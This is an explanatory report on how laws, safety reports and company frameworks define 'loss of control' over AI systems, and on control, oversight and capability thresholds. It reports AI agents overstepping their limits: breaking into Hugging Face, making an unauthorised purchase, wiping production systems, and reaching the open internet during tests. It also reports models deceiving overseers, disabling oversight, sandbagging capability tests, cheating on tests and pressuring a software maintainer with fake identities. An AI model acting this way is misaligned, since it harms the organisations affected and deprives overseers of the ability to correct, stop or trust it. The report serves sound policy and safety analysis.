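# Loss of control over AI systems: what it means, whether unauthorised multi-agent action counts, and capability thresholds for autonomous cyber operations

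## Background: AI agents, their limits and safety frameworks

Loss of control over an AI system means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) traces the worry to Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener, who wrote about such machines before anyone had built them. The phrase appears in a California statute, a European code of practice and the safety policies of some AI companies, but their drafters disagree over how severe and how lasting the situation must be for the term to apply. The disagreement became a practical one in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

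### From model to agent

A large language model, on its own, takes in text and produces text. It can write a command to delete a file, but other software has to run the command. Developers make an agent by supplying that software, which Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) divide into two parts in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*. The harness runs a loop in which the model plans a step, the harness turns the plan into an action and feeds the result back as text, and the model plans again. The scaffold gives the model tools to act with, such as a web browser, and sometimes aids like a memory. Reid and colleagues do not count a system without the loop as an agent, because the loop lets it try something, register the failure and try something else.

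Suppose a company asks an agent to find out why its website is slow. The model proposes reading the server's logs, and the harness fetches them. The logs contain an error, so the model proposes changing a settings file, then running a test, then making another change. This may go on for hundreds of rounds. Agents are useful because a person can set the goal without specifying the steps, but this also makes them hard to supervise, since nobody knows what the steps will be until the agent takes them.

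Several things limit how an AI agent carries out a task. Instructions are the weakest limit, since they reach the model as text and work only as far as the model follows them. Agents are also limited by what they can access and what they are allowed to do. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the research organisation Apollo Research, call these affordances and permissions. Affordances are the resources and opportunities an agent has for acting on the world, such as an internet connection or an email account. Permissions are the authorisations to use them. For example, an agent may be able to connect to a social media site and read posts there without having permission to publish any. Another may have permission to publish but be unable to do so because it has no connection to the site. An unauthorised action is one outside the scope or permissions that the operator gave, whether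 or not any technical barrier stood in the way.

Developers often run agents inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that limits what the agents can reach, for instance by cutting off the internet or most of the file system. A containment failure occurs when an agent reaches a system that its sandbox should have blocked. Monitoring means inspecting a running agent's actions, and can be done by people or by other software, including AI models.

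Reid and colleagues define a multi-agent system as one in which more than one agent operates and the agents can change what the others do or know, whether through direct messages or a folder they all read and write. Copies of a single design count as separate agents because each has its own context. As of mid-2026, Reid and colleagues had not seen an organisation deliberately connect different agents across several business functions through explicit protocols, though coding products did start teams of worker agents. Agents acting for different employees could also interact through shared documents, calendars or code, so a multi-agent system can exist without anyone having designed it.

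### Where people exercise control

Bengio and colleagues define control as the ability to influence a system's behaviour in a desired way, including by adjusting or halting it. For an agent, that ability is used at different moments, and it can fail in a different way at each.

An operator first sets the agent's task, but this constrains the agent least because a goal in words leaves so much open. Limiting the agent's access constrains it more. Security engineers have long followed the principle of least privilege, granting only the permissions that a task needs, and Stix and colleagues recommend it for AI systems too. The principle is harder to apply when agents can start other agents. Reid and colleagues advise that new agents should generally receive only a subset of the permissions of the agent that created them. An operator can also build approval checkpoints into the harness, so that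 it waits for a person's consent before certain actions. This is called having a "human in the loop", and it is easy to undo by accident. Stix and colleagues point out that an agent with permission to run any code on a machine can act without the user's knowledge.

A person overseeing AI agents has to keep up with their pace and understand the record of their actions. Additional agents make both harder, because there are more actions and messages to read and the cause of an event may lie in an exchange between two agents rather than in either one's log. A failure can also spread through a multi-agent system faster than a person can intervene. Reid and colleagues therefore want oversight to rely more on automatic guardrails than on a person who receives an alert and decides what to do.

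People can correct an agent by giving it a new instruction or narrowing its permissions, and its developer can also train the model further. They can stop it by ending its process, cancelling its passwords or disconnecting the machine. Either way, somebody must first notice the problem. Stopping the agent does not always stop the harm, because it does not recall emails the agent has already sent, and programs the agent has started elsewhere may keep running.

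### Capability, propensity and safeguards

Whether a seventeen-year-old can drive her parents' car is a question of capability, and how likely she is to take it without asking is a question of propensity. The locked drawer where her parents keep the keys is a safeguard. She may be able to drive but unwilling to take the car even if the keys were left out, or she may be willing and stopped only by the locked drawer. The neighbours see the car in the driveway in either case, so they can't tell which is true. Her ten-year-old brother would love to take the car but can't drive, which will stop him only until he learns.

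An AI system with a clean record may lack the ability to do harm, have the ability but not tend to use it, or run into a barrier every time. Stix and colleagues use "capability" for what a system can do under ideal conditions and "propensity" for what it tends to do in actual use. According to Bengio and colleagues, severe loss of control requires sufficient capability, a harmful propensity and a deployment that offers the opportunity. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists claims a company might make to show that a misaligned model, one whose behaviour conflicts with what people intend, will not cause severe harm: the model cannot carry out the task alone, it reliably applies human values or follows instructions, oversight would catch it, or it has no access to the means. Each claim needs its own evidence, because evidence for one does not support the others, and a year without incidents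 could fit any of them.

"Willing" is shorthand here. Reid and colleagues caution that such words describe a pattern of behaviour and its effects, without implying human-like intent. Propensity is also not a fixed trait. Bengio and colleagues describe laboratory experiments in which models given a goal to achieve "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about having done so. These experiments are good evidence that the models could do this, but much weaker evidence of how often they would under ordinary instructions. Propensity can also distort the measurement of capability. In other experiments, models scored lower than usual on capability tests after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions on their deployment.

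Stix and colleagues describe a case in which a user asked Operator, an OpenAI agent that works through a web browser, just to find the cheapest option for a purchase. Operator bought the item without asking. It had the capability to buy things and the means to pay. OpenAI had trained it to seek consent before irreversible actions, but such training only reduces the model's propensity to act without consent, so the unwanted act remains possible. A payment page that required the user to type in a code would have blocked the purchase regardless of the model's propensity.

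### Some words from computer security

Skill at breaking into computers matters to loss of control because sandboxes and monitoring systems are themselves computer systems. OpenAI says in its framework that a model that could get past such safeguards and carry out long sequences of actions without human direction might undermine the company's ability to track and reduce every other risk. Companies commonly use three terms to describe when a model's skill becomes too dangerous.

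A zero-day is a software flaw unknown to those who could fix it, so they have had zero days to prepare. Installing updates does not help, because no update exists for the flaw. An exploit is a working way to take advantage of a flaw, and finding a flaw does not automatically produce one. Finding flaws also helps defenders. Google's Big Sleep agent looks for zero-days so that developers can fix them, and Bengio and colleagues credit it with directly foiling an attempt to exploit a vulnerability in 2025.

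A hardened target is a computer system with strong, maintained defences, such as current updates, few entry points, tight permissions and active monitoring. Hardening comes in degrees, so an agent's success against a neglected server is poor evidence of what it could do to a bank's systems.

An end-to-end operation is a cyberattack carried out from reconnaissance, the gathering of information about a target, to the final objective, such as stealing data. It requires several skills, so being able to do one step is not enough. Even a small failure rate at each step adds up over a long attack. If an attack takes ten steps, each succeeds 90% of the time and a single failure ends the attempt, the whole attack succeeds only about 35% of the time (0.9^10). If each step succeeds 99% of the time, the figure is about 90%. Modest gains in reliability can therefore turn a model that helps with parts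 of an attack into one that completes it. The agentic loop improves the odds further, since an agent that can recover from a failed step and try another way does not have to get each one right the first time.

### Safety frameworks and capability thresholds

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests its models for and which safeguards follow if it finds them. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models and was then called ARC Evals, developed the idea in 2023. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) defines such a policy as one that states what level of capability the developer can handle safely with its current protections, and when it would be too dangerous to continue. METR hoped to win over both people who wanted a moratorium on AI development and people who thought the alarm premature, since development would stop if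 tests found danger and otherwise continue, provided the tests were accurate. Anthropic published its policy on 19 September 2023. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, the company highlighted its commitment to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever its models' capabilities outpaced its ability to follow its own safety procedures. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve published policies by December 2025.

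Most of these policies rest on capability thresholds, which work as if-then rules. In an example from Bengio and colleagues, if a model can meaningfully help novices create and deploy weapons of mass harm, the developer will add enhanced security, deployment controls and real-time monitoring. To write such a rule, a company starts with a threat model, a plausible path from an AI system to a severe harm, and identifies the capability that would make that path possible. It then tests its models for that capability and applies the safeguards if it finds it. OpenAI's 2025 framework had two such levels. A model at the High level needed sufficient safeguards before deployment. A model at the Critical level also needed them during development, whether or not the company planned to release it.

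Developers can apply stronger safeguards without being certain that a model has crossed a capability threshold. During 2025, several did so for new models because they could not rule out that further testing would show the models had crossed one.

A model crosses a capability threshold because of what it can do, even if it has never done anything wrong. Agents can also act far outside their permissions without showing any ability that their developer had not already recorded. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as quoted by METR, requires signatories to define measurable risk tiers in terms of capabilities and allows them to include propensities as well. But a company that relies only on capability thresholds needs another rule for deciding what to do about a capable system that has misbehaved.

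### Why the definition matters

According to Stix and colleagues, California's Senate Bill 53 counts loss of control among the "critical safety incidents" that frontier developers should identify, respond to and report. A developer whose agents have done something unauthorised therefore has to decide whether the event counts as loss of control. Developers will send regulators many more reports if they interpret the term broadly than if they interpret it narrowly.

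Of the twelve policies METR counted, eight set conditions for halting a model's development and nine set conditions for halting its deployment. Only two of the twelve, xAI's and Naver's, explicitly named loss of control as a risk they covered. In the others, the closest triggers were specific capabilities, such as offensive hacking or automated AI research, so a company might not have to halt development or deployment even if everyone agreed that a loss of control had occurred.

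In 2023 METR doubted whether anyone could build tests that reliably caught early warning signs without constantly raising false alarms. Stix and colleagues see the same two risks in defining "loss of control". If the term covers Operator's unwanted purchase, it will appear in so many minor reports that officials may learn to ignore it. But limiting it to cases in which nobody can regain control would exclude every event that people manage to contain, including those they could still learn from in time.

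## How reports, laws and companies define loss of control

Suppose a company sets an AI agent to tidy its shared files and tells it not to delete anools, but the agent deletes a folder anyway. An employee notices, stops the agent within a minute and restores the folder from a backup. This seems to count as loss of control under a bill that two US senators introduced in September 2025, but it clearly does not under the definition in the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report. Most other definitions fall between these two, and for several of them the answer depends on how one reads a single word, such as "reliably".

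### The wordings side by side

Two of the definitions come from large international collaborations. One is in the International AI Safety Report, by Bengio and colleagues. The other is in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries.

American policy institutes have written their own definitions of loss of control. RAND researchers wrote one in 2025 for a report on emergency preparedness. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) wrote another in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, for the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), after four closed-door discussions with AI companies, researchers and policy experts. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) defined the term in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* so that they could judge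 how well 19 earlier studies supported concerns about it.

The wording matters more in legal texts. The European Union's code of practice lists loss of control as one of four systemic risks that companies must assess. In the United States, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would have the Department of Energy evaluate how likely loss-of-control scenarios are. California has already enacted Senate Bill 53 (SB 53). AGORA, an archive of AI laws, reproduces its text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) explains how the company plans to comply with both SB 53 and the European code. Stix and colleagues are the source for the wordings quoted here from RAND, the European code and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill.

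| Source | Wording | Does it cover the agent stopped within a minute? |
|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report (Bengio and colleagues) | Systems that "operate outside of anyone's control, and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible" | No |
| *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* | Advanced systems that "come to operate outside of human control, with no clear path to regaining control" | No |
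| RAND | Human oversight "fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI", with "potentially catastrophic consequences" | Probably not |
| IST (Tkeshelashvili and colleagues) | An operator "no longer able to prevent, constrain, or revert undesired and unintended outcomes" | No, because the backup worked |
| Uuk and colleagues | "developers are no longer able to reliably predict or steer an AI system's behavior" | Arguable |
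| EU code of practice | People "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" | Arguable |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | A system that "behaves contrary to its instruction or programming by human designers or operators", or does any of six other things | It seems so |
| California's SB 53 (AGORA) | "Loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury" | No, because nobody was hurt |
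| OpenAI | "the inability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" | Arguable |

The Hawley–Blumenthal definition lists seven kinds of behaviour joined by "or", including disobeying an instruction, exceeding the intended scope and subverting a shutdown mechanism. The last item is behaving unpredictably "so as to be harmful to humanity". Read literally, the condition about harm applies only to that item, so deleting a folder against instructions would meet the definition. A developer's lawyer could argue that the word "otherwise", which begins the last item, implies that the behaviour in the earlier items must be harmful to humanity too. That reading would leave the Department of Energy with far fewer minor incidents to deal with, but it isn't the natural one.

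The word "reliably" makes the EU code's definition difficult to apply. Stix and colleagues argue that the code's wording could already apply to AI systems in use. They mention models that cheat to get high scores on tests, and a coding system that wiped an entire production database after its user had told it to change nothing. In neither case could the user rely on the system to do as it was told. One could object that the code concerns the loss of an ability, and that a single lapse does not prove such a loss. The wording leaves unclear how many lapses would.

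### Whose control

The International AI Safety Report, by Bengio and colleagues, refers to systems outside "anyone's" control. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, writing for IST, refer to the operator's control, and Uuk and colleagues to the developer's. The choice matters when the operator and the developer are different parties. Suppose a hospital can no longer stop an agent it rents, but the company that runs the underlying model can cut off the service. The hospital, as operator, has lost control by IST's definition, but the case doesn't meet the International AI Safety Report's definition as long as the company can act.

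In the reverse case, criminals steal a copy of a model and it does exactly what they ask. Uuk and colleagues' wording would literally apply, because the developer can no longer steer that copy, but they have in mind systems that resist people, and the criminals still control the model. SB 53 deals with the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, under a separate heading from loss of control, which suggests that its drafters also considered theft a different problem.

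The EU code refers to "humans", which could mean humanity in general or the people responsible for the model. The hospital's case counts as loss of control under only one of these readings.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that writers on the subject often discuss losing control without first explaining what control is or what it means to have it. Uuk and colleagues do explain it, using four kinds of control that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy distinguished in 2020. For example, a traveller wants the cheapest flight to Rome on Friday. Under explicit control, an agent follows the words literally and may book a route with two nights in airports. Under implicit control, it applies common sense and rules that route out. Under intention-based control, it also works out that the traveller needs to arrive in time for a wedding. Under delegated control, it books the trip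 without waiting for a request, because it calculates that the traveller would approve.

Uuk and colleagues define loss of control as a failure of implicit or intention-based control. They leave out explicit control because literal obedience is itself unsafe, and delegated control because the system no longer waits for anyone's command. In Yampolskiy's scheme, an agent with more room to interpret requests makes fewer mistakes from taking them too literally, but is harder to predict. Developers therefore deliberately give up some control whenever they make an agent more useful in this way. If reliable prediction is part of the definition, it is hard to say when this deliberate reduction becomes a loss of control, since nobody reliably predicts each step of an agent that is working properly.

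Uuk and colleagues also separate control from alignment. They call a system developer-aligned if it robustly pursues the objectives its developers intend. A perfectly aligned system stays controllable, but a misaligned one may too if the safeguards around it are good enough. Finding that a model has unwanted goals is therefore bad news, but it doesn't by itself mean that control has been lost.

### Whether people can get control back

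The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report described systems outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". Stix and colleagues pointed out that this left unclear whether the definition covered cases where people could regain control, but only with extreme difficulty and at great cost. The 2026 edition includes these cases, describing regaining control as either "extremely costly" or impossible. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* keeps the older phrase.

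The phrases set different tests. Whether a path is clear depends on what people know at the time, so the answer can change within days. Recovery can be extremely costly before anyone knows it, and people may find out only after the recovery effort. An official classifying an incident in its first days could apply the Singapore wording to what is known so far. Under the newer wording of the International AI Safety Report, the official would have to predict how costly recovery will be, and the definition gives no figure for "extremely costly".

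*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the International AI Safety Report's narrow definition because it confines emergency planning to catastrophic and existential cases, which call for different treatment and more urgency than the rest. The paper's taxonomy separates incidents where recovery is extremely costly from those where it is impossible. The impossible cases include outcomes short of extinction, ranging from dystopias to the complete marginalisation of humanity.

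Tkeshelashvili and colleagues word their definition slightly differently in their paper's summary and introduction. In the summary, the operator cannot prevent, constrain or revert the unwanted *outcomes*. In the introduction, the operator cannot prevent or constrain those outcomes, or return the *system* to a previous safe state. If the company in the opening example had kept no backup, it could not recover the folder, but it could still restart the agent in a few seconds. That might be a loss of control under the summary's wording, but probably not under the introduction's.

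Neither the EU code nor the Hawley–Blumenthal bill mentions recovery, so either could cover a developer that regained control in ten seconds as well as one that never did.

### Harm, and the conditions in California's law

The International AI Safety Report's definition does not require harm, so a system that ran harmlessly outside anyone's control for ever could in principle meet it. RAND's definition requires unintended consequences that are at least potentially catastrophic. A consensus statement from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, signed in Shanghai in 2025 by experts from universities, AI companies and independent organisations, similarly describes systems outside anyone's control "posing catastrophic and existential risks".

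SB 53 asks for actual injury. In AGORA's copy of the Act, the phrase "loss of control" appears in the legislature's findings, next to AI-enabled hacking and biological attacks, but the list of definitions has no entry for it. It appears again in the definition of a "critical safety incident", which covers four kinds of event:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
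- harm from a "catastrophic risk" that has materialised
- "Loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury"
- deception by a frontier model that "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, provided that this happens "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and shows "materially increased catastrophic risk"

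A catastrophic risk is defined separately as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evading the control of its developer or user.

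These conditions have some strange results. If a developer lost control of a frontier model and someone broke a wrist as a result, the developer would have to report it. If the model instead shut down a payment network, causing $900 million in losses but no injuries, the provision on loss of control would not apply, and the damage would seem to fall short of a catastrophe. That would leave the provision on deception, which requires no injury but applies only if the model deceives its own developer, not just a user or a stranger.

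The exemption for evaluations covers only tests *designed to elicit* the deceptive behaviour. This is reasonable, because researchers who set out to provoke deception should not have to report each success to the state. The exemption would not apply if a model deceived its developer during a test of programming skill. The developer would still have to decide whether the deception demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk, and the Act does not specify how large an increase counts as material.

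Developers must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, and must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions that determine which models and developers the Act covers, but this requirement does not include the definition of a critical safety incident.

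Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the Act did not cover the July break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI, which had once opposed the law, had by then asked the state to toughen it, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. New York and Illinois also have frontier AI laws with incident reporting (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026), so a developer may have to check the same event against several statutes.

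### How capable the system must be

Writers on loss of control disagree about how capable an AI system must be for the term to apply. Among those surveyed by Stix and colleagues, some tie it to systems more intelligent than people and others to artificial superintelligence, while the computer scientist Stuart Russell refers only to a "sufficiently capable machine". The Singapore Consensus of 2025 referred to "advanced AI systems such as AGI" (artificial general intelligence). The 2026 edition keeps the word "advanced" but no longer mentions AGI.

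SB 53 defines a frontier model as one whose training, including later modifications, used more than 10^26 operations. Developers may, but need not, report incidents with smaller models. Counting computation avoids judging a model's abilities and makes the law's scope easy to check, though a smaller model with broad permissions could do more damage than a larger one with none.

The International AI Safety Report's definition does not specify how capable a system must be. Bengio and colleagues add that the scenarios they have in mind would require substantially greater capabilities than AI systems had in early 2026, when they wrote. They list seven capabilities, including deception, evading oversight, and creating and maintaining copies of oneself, and say that experts do not agree on which combination would be enough.

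This is a forecast about what it would take to escape everyone's control, which is a separate question from what the term means. A computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, has essentially no intelligence, yet clearing one from the world's networks can take years. A moderately capable AI agent might also become extremely hard to stop if careless operators gave it wide access. If the definition required superhuman ability, no event involving a less capable system could count as loss of control, whatever the system did.

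The choice of definition also affects what researchers look for. Uuk and colleagues reviewed studies of eight properties, such as strategic deception and self-preservation, that would help a system seek power and resist correction. They judged loss of control "weakly plausible", which describes the strength of the evidence, not the probability. The studies mostly used artificial settings and models from mid-2025 or earlier, so the evidence was already old when the review appeared. The judgement also covers only power-seeking systems. They accept that a merely unpredictable system could meet their definition, but they did not assess that possibility, which is much closer to the case of the file-tidying agent.

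### When oversight fails

Overseeing an agent means knowing what it is doing, while controlling it means being able to change what it does. A shopkeeper who watches a burglary on a phone from another city has oversight without control. RAND's wording is based on oversight, as is METR's phrase about systems operating "beyond human oversight". Even specialists find the distinction hard to draw. Stix and colleagues cite the 2025 California Report on Frontier AI Policy as an example of a control-based definition, while *Reframing AI Loss of Control* cites what appears to be the same document as an example of an oversight-based one.

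*Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) describes a December 2025 incident at Amazon Web Services (AWS), a cloud computing provider. A coding agent received a routine task, fixing a bug, and deleted and rebuilt the production environment. The service was down for 13 hours. Oversight plainly failed to constrain the agent in time, and the consequences were unintended. RAND's definition would fit, except that a 13-hour outage is hard to call potentially catastrophic. The International AI Safety Report's definition does not fit at all, because people recovered the service.

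Oversight can also lapse while the agent behaves well. Bollinger and colleagues, who interviewed 14 practitioners, found that people review an agent's work less critically once it has proved useful. They lose track of what it has done and gradually hand over decisions they never meant to. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* includes "passively ceding control" in its definition of loss of control. Bengio and colleagues call this passive loss of control and set it aside to focus on systems that actively undermine control. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues make a similar distinction between losing control *to* AI and losing control *of* it.

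Developers are also at risk of passive loss of control. Casper and Mindermann warn that frontier companies increasingly use AI to oversee AI, including in safety evaluations, so the people in charge may struggle to understand and verify the oversight. If failed oversight is enough to count as loss of control, a company could lose control gradually without any event it would recognise as an incident.

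The number of loss-of-control incidents depends on the definition. Bollinger and colleagues cite the Loss of Control Observatory, a project of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. It collected more than 183,000 conversations with AI systems that users had shared publicly, and identified 698 credible incidents related to scheming, the covert pursuit of unintended goals, between October 2025 and March 2026. But Bollinger and colleagues write, in June 2026, that they could not validate their detection methods against real incidents because there were no confirmed ones. Both statements can be true if scheming is only a precursor of loss of control. However, elsewhere in the same paper they say that a chatbot that gets round a guardrail is "technically" a loss-of-control event, and by that standard there must have been thousands. They want to treat loss of control as a matter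 of degree, as do Stix and colleagues with their three degrees and IST with its warning levels. That is sensible, but counting incidents still requires setting a minimum degree that qualifies as loss of control.

*A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) classifies the end of an agent's attempt at a task as completion, a safe stop or an escape. In a third of the evaluations it reviews, researchers had grouped safe stops with outcomes that were out of scope or broke the specification, so the results don't distinguish an agent that stops at its limits from one that exceeds them. Only a fifth of the evaluations recorded safe stops and escapes as separate outcomes.

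### What the companies have written

OpenAI defines loss of control twice in its framework. The definition in the section on risk tiers follows the EU code almost word for word. The definition in the list of risk categories has the same core but also covers a model evading the controls of its developer or user, and autonomous conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. OpenAI calls most of its loss-of-control tiers exploratory.

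The additions closely resemble SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, except that OpenAI's definition of loss of control leaves out cyberattacks. The Act's passage about crimes starts with cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. OpenAI has a separate category for cyber offence, but describes it as the risk of *enabling* large attacks, for instance by lowering the barriers for malicious actors. An attack that a model carried out without anyone's direction could still count as loss of control under OpenAI's wording, because the model would probably have evaded somebody's controls or shown that nobody could reliably direct it. The omission may therefore make little practical difference, though OpenAI's staff would have to infer that such attacks are covered, while SB 53 lists them explicitly.

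OpenAI also limits the framework to risks of severe harm, including more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. The file-tidying agent might fit the company's definition of loss of control, but the harm would be far too small for the framework to apply.

Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework, as quoted by Stix and colleagues, concerns abilities that could help a system "undermine human control". This describes something a model can do, whereas loss of control is a situation people find themselves in. According to METR's December 2025 comparison, Anthropic's policy was among those that did not explicitly name loss of control as a covered risk.

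### Aviation, nuclear power and defence

Stix and colleagues found no agreed meaning of "loss of control" in the AI literature. Most of the 130 works they reviewed did not use the phrase, although they had chosen the works for their relevance to future AI risks. They also found no common definition across industries with long experience of dangerous machinery, and most of these industries had no single meaning for the phrase internally.

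In aviation and space, "loss of control" can mean that an aircraft leaves its intended flightpath, that a remote pilot cannot command a drone, or that a space station has become uncontrollable after debris hit it. In the nuclear industry, it can mean a runaway chain reaction, as at Chernobyl, or the loss of a licensed radioactive source. Military documents use the term for an enemy taking over a weapon, lost or stolen information, mishaps in air combat, and interference with command. Car safety regulators use it for a vehicle that rotates away from the path its driver intended.

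These industries' definitions seem to offer little that a definition for AI could reuse. A missing radioactive source doesn't act, and a captured missile is still controlled by people, though the wrong ones. Stix and colleagues add that none of these industries has had to account for a machine that might itself cause the loss of control, as an AI agent could.

Under the flightpath usage, an aircraft that leaves its intended path has lost control even if it returns with nobody hurt. By that standard, the agent that deleted the folder was out of control for up to a minute. Pilots and accident investigators have good reason to want a term for such moments, because they can learn from a recovered aircraft before another one crashes, but the term would be awkward in a law that required every such moment to be reported.

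Tkeshelashvili and colleagues draw a lesson from the same industries, but not a definition. They write that in accidents with aircraft, nuclear plants and medical devices, sophisticated systems that had been extensively tested still behaved in ways their operators could not correct in real time. What matters in such accidents is how long people have to act, and none of the definitions in the table mentions time. Responding within a minute was fast enough to save a folder that had a backup, but an agent with access to a bank account could empty it in less time.

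## Kinds and degrees of lost control

Suppose a hospital pharmacy orders its medicines through an AI agent with a working off switch. A faulty scanner has been overcounting the insulin for three weeks, so the pharmacist's screen shows full shelves and nobody turns the agent off. Whether the hospital still has control depends on whether control requires only the ability to stop the agent, or also the information needed to know when to stop it.

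### What it takes to be in control

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* defines people as being in control when they can choose realistic goals and dependably reach them, provided that the result was not "a foregone conclusion". A goal is a state of the world that somebody wants. The condition about foregone conclusions excludes outcomes that would have happened regardless, so wanting the sun to rise gives nobody control over the sunrise. The definition doesn't mention power over any particular thing, and such power may not be enough to reach a goal. In the paper's example, a farmer who has a great harvest but can't cook will stay hungry.

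Control in this sense has four requirements. People must be able to set and change goals. They need a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. They need enough possible responses, with enough speed and reach, to deal with whatever gets in the way, which cyberneticists call requisite variety. And the parts of the system must pursue compatible goals. The hospital's goal is that no ward runs out of insulin, and its problem is at the sensing stage of the loop. It would lack variety if the agent could order from only one supplier and that supplier closed. It would have an alignment problem if the agent saved money by letting stocks run low.

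*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) analyses that loop in more detail, using a method that safety-critical industries have used for decades. The method treats a system as a controller acting on a process. The controller sends commands through actuators, sensors report what the process did, and the controller updates its picture of the process before acting again. The system must also stay within safety constraints, and control is lost if it goes outside them. For the pharmacy, one constraint might be to always hold at least two days' insulin.

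Every part of the loop can fail. The controller may follow a bad rule, or apply a good rule to wrong information about the process. An actuator may not carry out a command, as when a supplier's website drops an order. The process may change, for example if a new diabetes clinic doubles demand. Sensors can misreport, and delays can make a correct command useless. Barrett and colleagues add that an accident can happen even when every component works as intended, and that an AI system can be the controller or the thing controlled. The pharmacy's agent is both, because it controls the stock and is controlled by the pharmacist. The faulty scanner feeds both loops, so the pharmacist's supervision does not help.

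The two accounts differ on when the hospital loses control of its insulin supply. On the goals account, it loses control when the scanner breaks, because from then on only luck keeps the wards supplied. On the engineering account, it loses control when the stock falls below two days' worth. Until then, it has a broken scanner but has not breached a constraint.

The hospital lost control of the agent even though nothing stopped the staff from switching it off. People can't achieve much with a switch if they don't know when to use it, so control has to include knowing what the agent is doing. The European code's wording, about losing the "ability" to shut a model down, gives some support to the view that the hospital never lost control. But the staff had that ability only in a limited sense, because they didn't know when to use it.

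Whether control has been lost also depends on whose control is meant and at what level. The scanner's manufacturer may have spotted the fault in its own data. The hospital still runs its wards and can go back to counting boxes by hand once it learns of the fault.

The goals account is very broad. Under it, a hospital whose only supplier went bankrupt would lose control of its insulin with no AI involved, and *Reframing AI Loss of Control* accepts that such losses have long existed. It also allows that people might stay in control of what they care about without controlling the AI systems that provide it. That seems too permissive if nobody can correct those systems, because people change their minds and the account itself requires that they be able to reset their goals. The engineering account is narrower and easier to apply, but Barrett and colleagues worked it out only for a simple control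 system in operation and left systems with several AI agents for later work.

### Misalignment, malfunction and other near neighbours

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe a simple case of misalignment in which an agent was trained on a video game where the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers moved the coin to the middle, the agent ignored it and kept going right. It had learned the wrong goal, but nobody had lost control of it.

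A harder case is one the UK AI Security Institute reported in August 2026, after testing agents on cyber tasks with internet access permitted. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), one agent tried to get malicious code accepted into an open-source project and used fake identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, read the agents' prompt and concluded that they had found loopholes in the rules without breaking any. If that is right, the agents were misaligned with the testers' intent but not with their written instructions. Either way, it doesn't follow that the testers couldn't have stopped them.

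Stix and colleagues divide malfunctions into those that are misalignment and "pure malfunctions", which they expect to happen occasionally even if somebody solves the alignment problem. The two can be hard to tell apart from outside. Krueger (2026), in *Rogue AI is already here*, describes a safety director at Meta whose agent deleted her emails in bulk despite her repeated commands to stop. The model may have received the commands and carried on, which would be a problem with its propensities. Or the software around the model may have failed to pass them on, which engineers would call an actuator failure. In either case, she temporarily could not stop the agent by telling it to stop, but the developer would need to know the cause, because more training would not fix software that fails to relay messages.

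In one containment failure, the boundary was missing from the start. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its evaluation runs. The Institute for Security and Technology reports that in six of them, Claude models had reached the open internet and gained unauthorised access to the production systems of three organisations. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. In one run, the model reasoned that its planned action would be a real attack on the real internet, but then concluded that the environment was staged. Software it published ran on fifteen systems whose owners had no connection to the test.

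The models reached places the test environment was meant to keep them out of, so this was a containment failure even though they had no barrier to break through. It also resembles the pharmacy case, in that staff could presumably have ended any of the runs, the earliest of which dated from April, but nobody was monitoring them in real time. On the goals account, Anthropic had lost control of where its test agents went. Conversely, an agent can be out of control but still contained if it ignores every command inside a sealed sandbox.

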